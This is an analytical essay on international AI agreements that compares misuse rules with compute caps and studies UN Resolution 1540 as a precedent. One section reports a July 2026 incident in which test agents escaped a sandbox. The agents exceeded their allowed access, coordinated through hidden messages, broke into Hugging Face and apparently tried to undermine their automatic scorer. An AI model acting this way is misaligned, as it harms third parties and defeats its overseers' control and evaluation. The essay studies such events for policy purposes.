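# State Sovereignty in AI Agreements: Rules Against Non-State Misuse and Limits on Frontier Development

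## Two kinds of AI rule and the claim about sovereignty

Two kinds of rule recur in proposals for international regulation of artificial intelligence. A *non-state misuse rule* would require states to stop terrorists, criminals and other private actors from using AI to cause serious harm. A *development limit* would cap or set conditions on building the most capable AI systems, including a state's own, because people might lose control of them. Some argue that governments will agree to misuse rules fairly readily, as the UN Security Council did for weapons of mass destruction in Resolution 1540, but will resist development limits because these limit their own sovereignty.

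Both kinds of rule concern *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These models are very expensive to build but cheap to use. Kyle Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors* (2026) notes that a few hundred dollars buys access to models that reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. American and Chinese laboratories build the vast majority of the top models. Misuse rules mostly concern the users, who are spread around the world, while development limits mostly concern the few builders.

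### A pathogen and a training cap

A terrorist group without a trained biologist could ask a commercial model to help it make a dangerous pathogen. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University reports that several companies releasing models in 2025 could not rule out, in testing before release, that the models would substantially help novices develop biological weapons, and that the companies added safeguards (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, a Chinese-language volume on non-state misuse of AI and international security). Xiao cautions that the evidence so far consists more of risk analysis than of documented cases.

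A misuse rule would require every state to ensure that someone on its territory blocks the group's request. The state might make the attempt a crime, pass warnings to other governments, and require developers to train models to refuse. Chan proposes that the United States and China agree on common guidelines for what models may output on cyber, chemical and biological topics, so that a malicious user refused by a model from one country cannot simply switch to a laxer model from the other. None of these measures would stop either government from building a stronger model itself.

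A cap on training works differently. To train a model, a developer runs an enormous number of calculations that adjust its internal parameters, and the usual measure of that effort is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single step of arithmetic. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes the common treaty design: negotiators set a threshold of training compute and regulate any AI that exceeds it. (Experts still disagree about whether to count only the main training run or also the later work that improves a model.)

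*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, contains a full draft treaty. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP (a trillion trillion operations), require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Some existing models already exceed the cap. By the paper's figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed agreements, and the strict caps among them range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

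Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that the United States and China would lead and that would also restrict both countries. Neither could train a model above the cap, whether in a government laboratory or through a private company.

### Loss of control, and the incident of July 2026

The main reason for wanting such a cap is *loss of control*, in which AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and cannot reliably be corrected or stopped. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviews existing definitions and finds no consensus, particularly on whether control counts as lost if people can still get it back. It proposes three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent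 and as severe as human extinction.

An incident in July 2026 falls at the small end of that range. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. The models ran as agents, programs that plan and act by themselves. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the agents unexpectedly began leaving one another messages in a software store inside the sandbox. From 8 July they exploited a flaw in that store to reach the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public. OpenAI had not intended this. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, put the number of agents involved at nearly 700.

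The events before and after the break-in matter as much to the definition as the break-in itself, because they bear on whether people could correct the agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged odd network activity. Staff traced it to the test and advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the software store offline. OpenAI then took down the compromised copy, revoked credentials and closed the gaps it knew of. Testing resumed on 7 July, and within about two days agents had built a new message board and found a new route to the internet. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported catching and containing an intruder.

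Why the agents did it is less certain. OpenAI's first public statement (2026) described models "hyperfocused" on finding the solution to their test. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations, spent six days on OpenAI's premises and concluded otherwise. Platformer quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the automatic scorer, so that they could undermine it, and not for the answers. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra compares them to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage to swap it out. The researchers relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the hack, to read more than 70,000 messages, so their account of motive deserves more caution than the timeline does.

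Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party from start to finish on their own. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), rates it only Level 2 on a scale from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental compromise of the means of control). It also finds that the agents were fixed on completing their task and showed no sign of a broader goal. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI deactivated the research model that had driven most of it. The incident looks like what Stix and colleagues call a deviation.

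A misuse rule would have done little here, because there was no terrorist or criminal to stop. A rule to prevent a repeat would have to cover a leading American company's internal testing of a model it never planned to release, which raises the issue of sovereignty.

### The claim in two propositions

Sovereignty is a state's authority over its own affairs, including the authority to make law on its territory, keep secrets and turn inspectors away. Sun Chenghao, another contributor to the volume by Lu and colleagues, calls jurisdiction over territory its core. The Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute critical of Beijing, observes that China's proposed framework for global AI governance emphasizes sovereignty and state control. A rule's *sovereignty cost* is the authority a state gives up by accepting it. Part of that cost comes from *compliance checking*, which is any means by which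 others learn whether a state keeps the rule, from written reports to inspections. The *intrusiveness* of the checking is how far it reaches into the state's facilities, secrets and decisions.

The claim then divides into two propositions, and either could be true without the other:

1. Misuse rules align the interests of states, because each government wants private groups kept away from dangerous capabilities.
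2. Development limits bind the state itself and need intrusive checking, so governments will resist them.

Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, states proposition 1 most clearly. Zheng's essay and Chan's appear in the same collection, which grew out of a dialogue that Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, ran between American and Chinese experts. Brookings dates the collection 29 January 2026, and a Chinese version followed in March.

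Zheng acknowledges that trust between the two countries has eroded and their technological rivalry has deepened, but still sees advantages in cooperating against non-state misuse rather than on military or economic matters. The two governments see largely the same threats, and the subject is mostly technical, with less bearing on ideology or the balance of power. "The objective is not to constrain each other's AI development", Zheng writes; it is to restrict non-state actors' access to the most dangerous capabilities and to the inputs that enable them. The Chinese text, in the volume by Lu and colleagues, instead describes the aim as restricting the most dangerous and least controllable *uses*. The difference matters because a government can punish dangerous uses with ordinary criminal law, but to restrict access to capabilities and inputs it has to control who may obtain models and chips,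 which also affects companies and their lawful customers.

Zheng asserts the common interest more than demonstrating it, and the essay is one scholar's view, without official standing. Xiao (2026) takes a similar view in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calling non-state misuse the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. For malfunctions of frontier systems, a category that includes loss of control, Xiao suggests shared testing methods, incident reporting and release practices, but does not suggest a cap. Xiao is deputy director of the centre where Zheng works, so their views are not fully independent. But Jiang (2026), in *AI Side Events at the Munich Security Conference*, reports that European and American experts are converging on the same worry about misuse.

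The most telling evidence for proposition 2 comes from people who want a limit on frontier development. Scher and colleagues concede that under their proposed agreement the United States would give up its lead in AI and inspections could leak sensitive information. They also concede that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist. It would give inspectors ongoing physical access to AI chips, at least at first. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspectors.

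The table sets the pathogen rule beside the training cap.

| | Duty to stop a terrorist group getting help with a pathogen | Cap on the compute used to train a model |
|---|---|---|
| **Whom the rule binds** | The state, which must pass and enforce laws at home | The state, including its own laboratories, and through it every developer on its territory |
| **Whom others watch** | Suspicious users, and the companies whose models they use | Developers, data centres and government computing sites |
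| **Who loses an option** | The terrorist group; companies bear the cost of safeguards | The state, which gives up building a more capable model |

Both rules legally bind states, since states are the parties to either agreement. They differ in what a government promises (bottom row). Under the misuse rule it promises to use its authority against someone else, while under the cap it promises not to do something it may well want to do.

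The two kinds of rule also differ less than a table suggests, because "non-state actor" is a loose term. Li Qiang, a specialist in military law who contributed to the volume by Lu and colleagues, defines it broadly enough to include companies, universities and non-governmental organisations. Under that definition, OpenAI and DeepSeek are non-state actors, and a strict enough misuse rule could govern how they build their models.

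### What would count against each proposition

Evidence that governments want some of the misuse would count against Proposition 1. Covino and colleagues contrast the July incident with a cyber-espionage campaign of November 2025, in which Chinese state-sponsored operators directed Anthropic's model Claude. A rule aimed only at non-state actors would not cover such a campaign. That may make the rule easier to sign, but a government that relies on hackers it does not formally employ has a reason to keep the definition of "non-state" vague. Qi Haotian of Peking University, a supporter of cooperation, warns in the Brookings–Tsinghua collection that the state and non-state domains "are not insulated from one another", since models, talent and open-source tools cross between them. It would also count against the proposition if a government agreed with the rule's aim but refused the rule because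 the safeguards would burden its own companies more than its rival's.

In the same collection, Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings raises a different doubt. He endorses Chan's practical steps but asks whether they will be enough, since they are likely to work only if the major powers act with shared purpose instead of using the technology against one another. If that is right, the major powers' common interest in stopping terrorists does not by itself produce effective cooperation.

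The two halves of Proposition 2 can fail separately. The half about binding the state would weaken if governments limited their own frontier developers without being pushed. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would bar developers from building systems that surpass human cognition, as Common Dreams reports. The bill is weak evidence against this half, but would be strong evidence if it became law. A partial precedent is the 2024 agreement between the American and Chinese presidents that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. It restrains the two states themselves, though Zheng calls it largely symbolic. The agreement suggests that states can accept a limit on their own conduct when it is only a statement of principle, but it doesn't show whether they would accept one that others could check.

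The part of the claim about intrusive checking would be false if outsiders could verify a cap from a distance, but at present they could do so only in part. Satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, which Koopmanschap and Barten equate to roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring every cluster of more than 16 such chips, a threshold some 600 times lower. Satellite images also do not show what the chips are computing.

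Proposition 2 assumes that a state values the option of building ever more capable models more than it fears losing control of them, and the most serious challenge to the proposition is that this may be false. A government that saw an uncontrolled model as a danger to itself, much as it sees a terrorist with a pathogen, would lose little it wanted by accepting a cap, provided that its rivals accepted one too. The July incident gave governments some reason to think this way, and according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, it added urgency to planned US–China talks. However, the American proposal in that report was for laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks.

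## How Resolution 1540 binds states to police non-state actors

The main precedent for a misuse rule is the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540*, which requires every country to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists, smugglers and other private actors. The Council adopted it unanimously on 28 April 2004. It took effect without any state signing or ratifying it, and it makes no provision for inspections.

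### What the paragraphs require

The first five paragraphs begin with "Decides", the verb the Council uses when it means to bind states:

1. States may not support non-state actors who try to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use these weapons or their means of delivery (missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems specially designed for the purpose).
2. States must adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that forbid non-state actors to do any of these things. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices and financing.
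3. States must set up domestic controls over the weapons and over the materials, equipment and technology that go into them. They have to account for such items, guard them, police their borders, license exports and transit, check who the final user is, and punish violations.
4. A committee of all fifteen Council members, usually called the 1540 Committee, reports to the Council on how states carry out the resolution.
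5. Nothing in the resolution changes the rights and duties of states under the three main weapons treaties: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention.

The later paragraphs are mostly requests. The Council calls upon states to draw up lists of controlled goods, strengthen the treaties they have joined, explain the new laws to industry and cooperate against trafficking. It also invites states with the means to help those without. In paragraph 4, too, the Council only "calls upon" states to send the committee a first report within six months. That wording is weaker than an obligation, although *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, an account by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, treats reporting as one.

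Paragraph 3 applies more broadly than the resolution's purpose suggests, because it does not mention non-state actors. As worded, it requires a government that owns a chemical or nuclear stockpile to guard and account for it, and a government that licenses exports to consider proliferation even when the buyer is another state. This rule against private misuse therefore also puts duties on the state's own facilities.

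Those duties stay light because each state decides what they require. The resolution does not define "appropriate" or "effective", as Arms Control Today's *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution on Denying Terrorists WMD* noted at the time.

### Who counts as a non-state actor

A footnote to the resolution defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in activities that the resolution covers. A person's job or employer therefore does not determine whether they are a non-state actor. An engineer who designs warheads in a government laboratory acts under state authority at work, but becomes one by selling the designs privately. A private firm that builds missiles under a government contract seems to fall outside the definition. The definition is much narrower than Li Qiang's, and it leaves open whether private AI laboratories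 are non-state actors.

The resolution therefore leaves states' own arsenals untouched. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France could vote for it without giving up any warheads, and so could Pakistan, whose ambassador told the Council at the same meeting that Pakistan would keep developing its nuclear and missile forces. Many governments without such weapons resented this. According to Reaching Critical Will, South Africa, Indonesia, Iran and Cuba still argued in 2007 that only completely eliminating these weapons would guarantee that they did not spread.

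The definition is least clear in a case like that of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the physicist who led Pakistan's bomb programme. In February 2004 Khan confessed on television to running a network that sold nuclear technology to other countries. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, doubts that the definition would have settled whether Khan was a non-state actor, because the network was closely tied to the Pakistani state, which had deliberately blurred the lines of authority so that it could deny involvement. The word "lawful" helps a little, since an official who sells secrets without legal authority would count as a non-state actor. But usually only the government in question knows what it authorised, and it may have good reason not to disclose it.

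### Why the Council could bind states without their signature

A treaty binds only the states that join it, and India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the NPT. The Security Council can bind all UN members without seeking their consent again, because under Article 25 of the UN Charter they agree, when they join, to accept and carry out its decisions.

The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* explains that a Security Council resolution passes with nine votes out of fifteen, provided none of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) vetoes it. Fifteen governments could therefore create duties for all 191 countries then in the UN.

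The Council also invoked Chapter VII of the Charter, under which it can order sanctions or the use of force in response to threats to the peace. In the open debate of 22 April, at the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), Brazil and Algeria argued that this was unnecessary because Article 25 already made the decision binding. Both suggested limiting any mention of Chapter VII to the first three paragraphs.

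Many states feared that the sponsors might later treat the reference as permission to punish or attack a country that failed to comply. This fear was understandable in 2004, because the United States and Britain had justified invading Iraq the year before by interpreting an earlier resolution in a way that other Council members disputed.

The sponsors denied any such intention. Britain's deputy ambassador said that the resolution was "not about coercion or enforcement", and Germany's ambassador, Gunter Pleuger, said that punishing a state would take another Council decision. But an American official told Arms Control Today that Chapter VII made the resolution "the toughest mandate" the UN could give. Both descriptions are accurate, because the duty is as binding as the Council can make it, but breaking it has no automatic consequence, and any permanent member can veto a penalty against itself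 or a friendly state.

### What the sponsors gave up to win the votes

President George W. Bush proposed the resolution in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2003. By then, several developments were pushing governments toward such a measure. Al-Qaeda was reportedly seeking weapons of mass destruction, and talks on a treaty against nuclear terrorism had stalled. Britain had suggested a counter-proliferation committee within the European Union, and the United States had launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, a coalition for intercepting suspicious shipments that had no legal instrument behind it. The Khan network was exposed while the resolution was being drafted.

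Arms Control Today reports that the United States took nearly three months to write its proposal, another three to persuade the other permanent members, and a final month to persuade the rest of the Council. American officials wanted to finish before the end of April because Pakistan, the most uneasy member, would take over the Council's presidency in May.

China objected to the word "interdict." The drafts of December 2003 called on states to cooperate to prevent shipments "and if necessary interdict" them, and China was wary of the American-led coalition that was already doing so. The final text uses vaguer language, calling on states to "take cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking." According to Datan, China was the last permanent member to agree, and did so only after "interdict" was removed.

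Pakistan wanted further changes to the draft. Before the vote, its ambassador, Munir Akram, said that the threat from non-state actors was not imminent and that existing treaties already dealt with it, RFE/RL reported. He also argued that a Council in which five nuclear powers hold the veto was the wrong body to oversee non-proliferation. The sponsors revised the draft three times. They limited the treaty provisions to states that had already joined the treaties, so that nobody could use the resolution to press Pakistan into the NPT. They also added the word "henceforth", which made clear that the resolution did not apply to past events. Arms Control Today interpreted this as an attempt by Pakistan to shield itself from further pressure over the Khan affair.

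Pakistan then voted in favour. In the record of the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004), where the vote took place, Akram endorsed the resolution's main aim, then warned that Pakistan "will not accept any demand for access, much less inspections" of its nuclear and strategic sites.

Germany and others complained that the early drafts did not mention disarmament. They got a mention into the preamble but not into the operative paragraphs, where Pleuger would have preferred it. Datan suspects that the sponsors left it out at first so that they could concede it later.

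The United States also made concessions. It had resisted any follow-up committee and accepted one only about two weeks before the vote. The committee's proposed term then grew from six months to two years. France told the Council that the committee would take all its decisions unanimously, and called this states' best guarantee of dispassionate implementation. Unanimity also allows any of the fifteen members to block a finding it dislikes.

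India was not on the Council, so it had no vote. In a letter sent the day before the adoption, it generally supported the draft but refused in advance to accept any externally prescribed standards that conflicted with its constitution, national interests or sovereignty (Nambiar, 2004, *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India*). Iran also backed the goal, so long as the means stayed within international law (Danesh-Yazdi, *Statement by Mr. Danesh-Yazdi on the Draft Resolution on Nonproliferation*). These critics accepted that non-state actors should not have such weapons, but they objected to the Council's role and to what it might do next.

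### How compliance checking works in practice

Checking compliance starts with a report in which a government describes the laws and controls it has or plans to have. The 1540 Committee and its Group of Experts, a small staff of specialists, keep a table for each country, called a matrix, that compares the resolution's requirements with the country's measures. On exports, the matrix covers legislation, licensing authorities and lists of controlled goods. It records whether a country has a law, but enforcement, such as how often customs officers open containers, is harder to capture in a table. Officials at a Japanese–Philippine forum in March 2026 warned that licensing procedures and control lists alone no longer show whether a system works.

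The Stimson Center notes that the 1540 Committee's experts, unlike the staff of other Security Council committees, have no agreed mandate to engage with a country unless it prompts them. They may not directly suggest how a particular country might best carry out the resolution, and the Committee has no systematic way of telling a government which of its gaps is most dangerous. Committee members have disagreed about whether the experts should only monitor progress or also evaluate it.

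Visits require an invitation, and four countries issued one in the year to November 2025, each for help with an action plan. Countries can also volunteer to review one another, but the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2023) counted only seven peer reviews since 2004.

Much of the Committee's other work is helping states comply. A government that lacks the lawyers or equipment to do so can request help, and the Committee tries to match the request with an offer from another state or an organisation. The 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025) lists 46 states and 20 organisations that offer help. Only five new requests arrived in 2025, and in 2022 there were none that needed matching. The low numbers might mean that most countries have what they need, though the Council evidently suspected otherwise in 2022, when it told the Committee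 to review how well the matching worked.

Written guidance on the resolution has come slowly. In 2011, the Council asked the Committee to consider preparing a technical guide. The Committee approved its first guide, on export controls, in 2025, and following it is voluntary.

The figures for reporting look good at first sight. By Datan's count, 112 countries had reported within about a year of the vote. By November 2025 the number was 185 out of 193, and eight countries had never reported at all. But the total was also 185 in March 2023, so letters and offers of help have not moved any of the last eight since then. No penalty has followed either. The numbers fall off as the task gets harder:

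| Step | Countries |
|---|---|
| Sent at least one report (November 2025) | 185 |
| Named an official as point of contact (March 2026) | 157 |
| Submitted a voluntary action plan (November 2025) | 39 |

Even when a state has named a contact, that may not achieve much. The Stimson Center reports that when researchers surveyed 105 of these officials in 2020, 34 replied, and many said they found reporting difficult or were unclear about their role.

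Laws are a better test than reports, and the record on laws is patchier. *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, notes that six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have enacted national export control legislation. Paragraph 3 made export controls compulsory for all eleven in 2004, including East Timor, which joined the association only recently but has been a UN member since 2002. The other five may control some exports under customs or criminal law, but six of eleven is a modest result nearly 22 years after a binding Security Council decision. The Committee's chair told the Council in 2025 that states had made significant progress and that full implementation "remains a long-term task", a phrase the chair had also used in 2023.

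The Committee's mandate runs until 30 November 2032, under a ten-year extension that the Council approved unanimously in 2022. After comprehensive reviews in 2009, 2016 and 2022, the Committee must complete the next before December 2027, and it invited governments to update their information by the end of May 2026 (1540 Committee, 2025). When the annual briefing was due in March 2026, the Council had not yet appointed a chair for the Committee, so the United States gave the briefing as that month's Council president, and several members complained about unfilled posts in the Group of Experts.

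### The complaint that the Council made law for the world

India's letter made the sharpest constitutional objection, accusing the Council of assuming "legislative and treaty-making powers" that the Charter does not give it. Normally a state helps to negotiate a rule, and then its parliament decides whether to accept it. With Resolution 1540, fifteen governments, five of them with permanent seats, told every parliament to pass laws on a given subject. Brazil asked for wording that would respect the independence of national legislatures. Akram told the Council that it "cannot legislate for the world" and voted for the text on the understanding that the Council was not doing so.

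The Council had done something similar once before, after the September 11 attacks in 2001, when Resolution 1373 obliged all states to act against the financing of terrorism. But Datan notes that the Council took much of that text from a treaty governments had already negotiated. The Council had no such treaty to draw on for Resolution 1540, which also required more of states.

The resolution's defenders had three answers, some stronger than others. One was that the Council had set a goal and left the legislation to each country. Countries did keep control of the details, but they could no longer choose to have no criminal law on the subject. Another was that other governments had been heard. Until March 2004 only the five permanent members formally negotiated the text, but drafts leaked freely, campaigners pressed for an open debate, and more than a quarter of the UN's members asked to speak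 in it. Some of the changes to the text came out of that process, though governments outside the Council had no vote on it.

The most persuasive answer was that the matter was urgent. Governments had been negotiating the nuclear terrorism treaty for about six years without result, and existing treaties barely covered private groups. Algeria conceded that the Charter gave the Council no mandate to legislate, but supported action anyway because of the gap and the danger. The Philippines called the resolution "an exceptional measure". Both Algeria and Pakistan wanted a negotiated treaty to follow, and Pakistan hoped the treaty would relieve the Council of the task.

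In 2004, Pakistan took comfort from the Committee's limit of "no longer than two years". That was reasonable then, but the Committee's mandate will have lasted more than 28 years by the time it expires. The Council's unanimous renewals, however, suggest that its members, at least, no longer regard the arrangement as a threat.

Poorer countries had a more practical complaint. The Philippine ambassador opened the debate in April 2004 by saying that the Philippines made no such weapons and had "nothing to proliferate", but would carry the same obligations as countries that made them. In 2007 South Africa, Indonesia, El Salvador, Pakistan and Peru told the Council that reporting was hard for small states, and New Zealand made a similar case for the Pacific islands.

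To prepare its national action plan, Costa Rica held a second workshop in April 2026, funded by Germany, for more than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and institutions. A country with few officials has to staff this work while also meeting the requirements of several overlapping treaties and export control schemes.

The reply is that smugglers look for the weakest border, so exempting poor countries would defeat the purpose. James Cunningham, the American delegate, spoke of terrorists who exploit weak export controls "in a variety of countries". Khan's network supports this, since centrifuge parts bound for Libya came from a factory in Malaysia. The argument justifies giving every country the same duty, but it also implies that those who benefit most should pay for it, which the resolution only invites them to do. In March 2026 Council members were still describing uneven capacities and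 limited access to technical help, particularly in developing countries.

### Shared interest, Council power and weak enforcement

The breadth of Resolution 1540 is weak evidence of how willingly states accepted it, because they could not decline. India would be bound whether or not it sent its letter. What governments did when they had a choice is better evidence of a common interest. In April 2005, after seven years of talks, the General Assembly adopted the nuclear terrorism convention by consensus. Most countries also sent their first report to the 1540 Committee quickly, though nobody could punish them for failing to do so. In 2004, even the resolution's sharpest critics endorsed its aim. Governments therefore seem to have wanted to keep these weapons from private groups, and their acceptance of that aim does not seem to have depended on pressure.

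Because the Security Council could bind every country, it imposed the duty on all of them just seven months after Bush's speech, including three nuclear-armed states that had stayed out of the NPT for decades. A treaty on the same terms would have taken years and would probably have missed some of the countries that mattered most.

The resolution's weak enforcement explains why the states whose votes were in doubt supported it. China agreed to support it after the reference to interdiction was removed, and Pakistan did so after receiving assurances about its arsenal and its past. Judging by its statement after the vote, Pakistan would almost certainly have opposed a text that included inspections. Pakistan had no veto, but China did, and China had already objected to much less than inspections. The United States might not have welcomed inspectors either, since it had resisted even the creation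 of a committee.

How much each factor contributed is a matter of judgement, since nobody put a stricter version to the vote. But the shared interest was strong enough for governments to accept a common duty to police private actors, on condition that each would judge its own compliance. This supports proposition 1 more narrowly than the unanimous vote suggests, and many governments have since been slow to carry out the duty.

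## What a Resolution 1540 for AI would require, and where state interests part

Resolution 1540 leaves each government to write its own laws and judge its own compliance, and governments accepted it largely for that reason. A version for AI could keep that design, but its duties would have to change. The existing duties rely on states being able to count dangerous items, guard them and stop them at a border, which is harder with a trained model because it is a file that can be copied and sent online.

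### From weapons materials to model weights

Resolution 1540 already covers some misuse of AI. Paragraph 2 requires every state to outlaw the development of a pathogen by terrorists, whatever tools they use, so it applies to a terrorist who uses a chatbot. The resolution also counts any relevant technology on a state's own control list as "related materials", so a government could bring a dangerous model under the resolution today by adding it to that list. But the resolution does not cover cyberattacks, and it has no specific provisions on companies that build models, rent out computing power or make DNA.

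An AI version would look roughly like this:

| Duty under Resolution 1540 | AI version | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Give no support to private actors seeking the weapons | Give criminals and armed groups no models, computing power or hacking tools for causing serious harm | Some governments use such groups |
| Outlaw acquisition, attempts and financing | Outlaw the use of AI to make such weapons or to attack vital infrastructure | Laws on weapons largely exist already |
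| Account for materials and guard them | Protect model weights against theft | A thief can copy a file and leave the original in place |
| License exports and check the final user | Check customers who rent large amounts of computing power or want models with fewer safeguards | Software crosses borders without passing customs |
| Control the technology and equipment that go into weapons | Make models refuse dangerous biological and cyber requests; screen DNA orders | The same answer may help a doctor or a network's defender |
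| Cooperate against trafficking | Share warnings about attempted misuse | A warning can reveal how a company detects misuse |

*Weights* are the parameters that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, so guarding them resembles guarding plutonium. But weights are harder to protect with an inventory check, because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place.

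DNA screening comes much later in a plot. Companies that make DNA to order compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and check who is buying. They can catch a dangerous order no matter which AI model helped plan it, even one that nobody controls. O'Hanlon considers screening the users of DNA synthesis tools a promising idea.

Companies would do most of this work, and they are concentrated in a few countries. A state without an AI laboratory has no model weights to guard, though it may still host a DNA synthesis company, a data centre or a hacking group.

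### Three proposals

Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, makes the most direct proposal: expanding Resolution 1540 itself to cover AI's part in developing, spreading and misusing weapons of mass destruction. This has the advantage of using a binding duty, a committee and a reporting system that already exist. Covering only these weapons would also limit the expansion to a subject on which governments already agree, though it would leave out attacks on banks or power grids. But Punzi's examples include kamikaze drones and killer robots, which states want for themselves. An expansion that restricted those would limit states' own arsenals, which the resolution did not do.

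Kim's *Artificial Intelligence*, an article from UNICRI, the UN's crime and justice research institute, covers the export controls in paragraph 3. A licensing officer normally considers what an item is, where it is going, how the buyer plans to use it and who the buyer is. Kim argues that with AI the officer has to rely mostly on the buyer's identity, because the other facts are much less informative.

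The controlled item itself is hard to describe. In 2020 the US government moved to control certain software for analysing geospatial imagery, partly based on whether it used a deep convolutional neural network. Ride-hailing companies and others objected that this criterion just described a widely used technique for classifying images. A buyer's stated purpose is also weak evidence of how a model will be used, because the buyer can retrain it. Kim cites a study in which researchers took a surveillance model trained on daytime colour images and adapted it to work at night, using only a set of infrared images. A buyer could adapt a civilian drone's software to find military targets in the same way. The destination of a shipment also matters less when software can be emailed and customers can rent computing power from abroad.

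Kim concludes that governments are unlikely to agree on which buyers are dangerous, apart from prominent terrorist organisations, because each judges by its own security and foreign policy. When one government refuses a licence, the buyer's government may conclude that it is being treated as a rival. Controls aimed at private actors could then gradually become controls on states, as several governments feared in 2004. Kim wants governments to agree on how to tell state from non-state actors, but does not suggest any criteria.

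Chan's three measures involve neither export licensing nor the Security Council. The first is common guidelines on what models may output. Under the second, the United States and China would share information about people who have tried to misuse models, such as sample prompts, patterns of behaviour and the groups probably involved. The third is emergency hotlines. If a group attacked one country and made the attack appear to come from the other, officials could use a hotline to establish the source before the crisis escalated.

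These steps are modest enough to be feasible, but they would cover only two countries. Zheng replies that attackers will look for the least regulated system anywhere. He wants Washington and Beijing to agree on red lines and then promote them more widely. The two governments would also press the UN for a clear statement of states' responsibilities to prevent misuse. Zheng's proposal is closer than Chan's to a Resolution 1540 for AI, but it rejects any comprehensive denial of technology.

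### The case against the nuclear model

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reject the comparison with nuclear weapons. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that others cannot get without them. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip, and they point to reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia's chips into China. Better algorithms also make developers less dependent on the best chips.

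Horowitz and Kahn add that even one old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. A group that cannot get the best model can therefore still get a useful one. AI is also a general-purpose technology. They observe that having more physics PhDs also makes it easier for a country to build weapons of mass destruction, yet nobody regulates advanced degrees like weapons.

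This argument is strong against relying on control of chips and models, but much weaker against the other duties. A law against making pathogens does not depend on any scarce input, and a plot still has physical steps, such as ordering DNA, at which someone can stop it. Horowitz and Kahn also considered it uncertain whether AI gives unskilled people real help with such weapons. That doubt is less reassuring now that, as Xiao reports, several companies have been unable to rule out such help in their own tests. Horowitz and Kahn prefer standards bodies and regulators, with institutions like the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration as examples to follow. That approach would suit model safeguards and DNA screening reasonably well.

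### Open-weight models

An *open-weight model* has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have gained much of their foreign following by releasing such models. American companies mostly keep their strongest models closed, though they publish some weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120B.

A duty to guard weights makes no sense once the developer has published them. Users can also remove a model's safeguards by retraining it until it stops refusing. The developer cannot see what users do with their copies and cannot recall them.

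A rule against publishing the most capable weights would favour companies that sell access to closed models, most of them American. Chinese developers would lose, and so would businesses, universities and governments elsewhere that run open models on their own machines without a foreign supplier's permission. At a Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for firm action against terrorists and criminals who abuse AI, but also urged countries to encourage open source and criticised exclusive "small circles" in technology, according to Xinhua, China's state news agency.

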